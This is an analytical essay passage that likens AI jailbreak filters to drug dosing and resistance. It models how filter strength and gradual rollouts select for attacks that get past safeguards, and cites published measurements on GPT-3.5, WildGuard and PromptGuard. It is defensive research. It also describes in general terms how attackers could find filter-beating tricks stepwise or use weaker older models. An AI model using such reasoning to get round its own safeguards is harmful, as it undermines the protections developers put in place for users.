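A developer might give a less capable model a weaker filter, because the model can do less harm or because a strong filter would cost too much to run. If weak filters bred resistance the way low drug doses do, attackers would develop resistant jailbreaks on that model and then use them on a more capable one.

The simple insecticide formula suggests that weak filters favor stronger attacks less than strong filters do. When a filter checks every request and stops a share *m* of ordinary attacks, an attack that always gets past it has an advantage of 1/(1 − *m*) over ordinary attacks in each round of copying. The table shows how long such an attack would take to grow from one in 1,000 attacks to half of them.

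| Ordinary attacks stopped | Successes per 1,000 ordinary attacks | Advantage of an attack that always passes | Rounds of copying to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 1.1 | 66 |
| 50% | 500 | 2 | 10 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 3 |
| 99% | 10 | 100 | 1.5 |

The weakest filter selects for better attacks most slowly, because nine out of ten people who try an ordinary attack succeed. It is still the worst filter, because it lets through 90 times as many ordinary attacks as the strictest one. A developer who compared filters only by how fast resistance spreads would therefore choose the worst one.

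The tests of GPT-3.5 by Shen and colleagues fit this pattern. Before OpenAI's update in November 2023, even a jailbreak that almost never failed had only about one and a half times the average success rate. Afterwards, the three old prompts that still usually worked had at least five times the average success rate, so attackers had more incentive to switch under the stricter defence.

High doses of a drug can avoid this problem by curing the patient, which leaves no resistant parasites to spread. A filter would have to stop all the improved attacks as well as the ordinary ones to achieve the same result. Filters may still have a counterpart to Day and Read's peak. Making a filter stricter should increase selection until attackers rarely find anything that works, and then reduce it.

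A weak filter could also speed up the search for new attacks, an effect the table leaves out. If beating a strong filter takes two separate tricks, and the first alone beats the weak filter, an attacker can find the tricks one at a time. That saves as much effort as knowing which of two layers blocked a request. Similarly, mild resistance to a drug can be a step towards strong resistance.

### Old models and gradual rollouts

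Developers often keep an older model available for a time after releasing a new one. If the older model has weaker safeguards, old attacks still work on it, so it doesn't select for new ones. In this respect, it is more like an untreated patient than an underdosed one. Like any refuge, it would slow the spread of better attacks only if people mostly ignored which model an attack works on, and it gives harmful answers in the meantime. Shen and colleagues' tests of successive versions of GPT-3.5 don't show which version attackers chose or whether they moved from one to another.

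A gradual rollout applies a new filter to a growing share of requests. If the filter is 90% effective, an attack that always passes gets through 1.1 times as often as an ordinary attack when the filter checks a tenth of requests, 1.8 times as often when it checks half, and 10 times as often when it checks them all. One round of copying at each of the first two stages would double the ratio of resistant to ordinary attacks, far less than the tenfold increase in the first round at full coverage. If each of those two stages lasted ten rounds, the ratio would rise about a thousandfold before the filter checked every request.

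A short rollout should therefore do little harm, and it lets the developer catch mistaken refusals early. A long one gives attackers time to learn about the filter while most of them can still use their old attacks. Developers could check their own records to see whether attacks that beat the new filter become more common before the rollout is complete. The public studies of jailbreaks don't include such figures.

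The model of mass drug campaigns suggests a related risk after a major update. If the update defeats most known jailbreaks, one that arrives from another platform immediately makes up a large share of the few still in use. If the developer then leaves the same safeguards in place, they continue to favour the imported jailbreak, just as routine treatment favours an imported strain after a campaign.

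But a larger share doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Plowe points out that the number of resistant malaria infections can fall while their share of all infections rises. Suppose 1,000 jailbreak attempts succeed each week, 100 of them with a method that the next update won't stop. If only 50 attempts succeed after the update, all with that method, the method's share of successes has risen from 10% to 100%, but its number of successes has halved. The developer should judge the update by the total number of successes and use the share to decide what to fix next.

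### Does beating a weak filter help against a strong one?

In the few available comparisons, attacks that pass a weaker filter are somewhat more likely than others to pass a stronger one, but most still fail. Luo and Han's measurements give a rough idea of the difference. WildGuard, the stronger of two filters that read requests, reduced attack success to about 20% of its level without a filter. Among attacks that had already passed PromptGuard, the weaker one, the figure works out to about 28%.

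However, those attackers had not adapted to either filter. The comparison with underdosing depends on whether attackers who have learned to beat a weak filter then need less time to beat a strong one. *Peer Pressure* comes closest to answering this, because its attackers got better at beating WildGuard by training against other filters. But those filters were improving at the same time, and the best of them ended up stronger than WildGuard, so the attackers were not moving from a weak filter to a strong one.

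A direct test would have one group of attackers start on the weak filter before moving to the strong one, while another group spent all its time on the strong one. If the first group got past the strong filter sooner, weak filters on cheap models would be putting expensive models at risk. If it didn't, the main objection to a weak filter would be that it lets attacks through.
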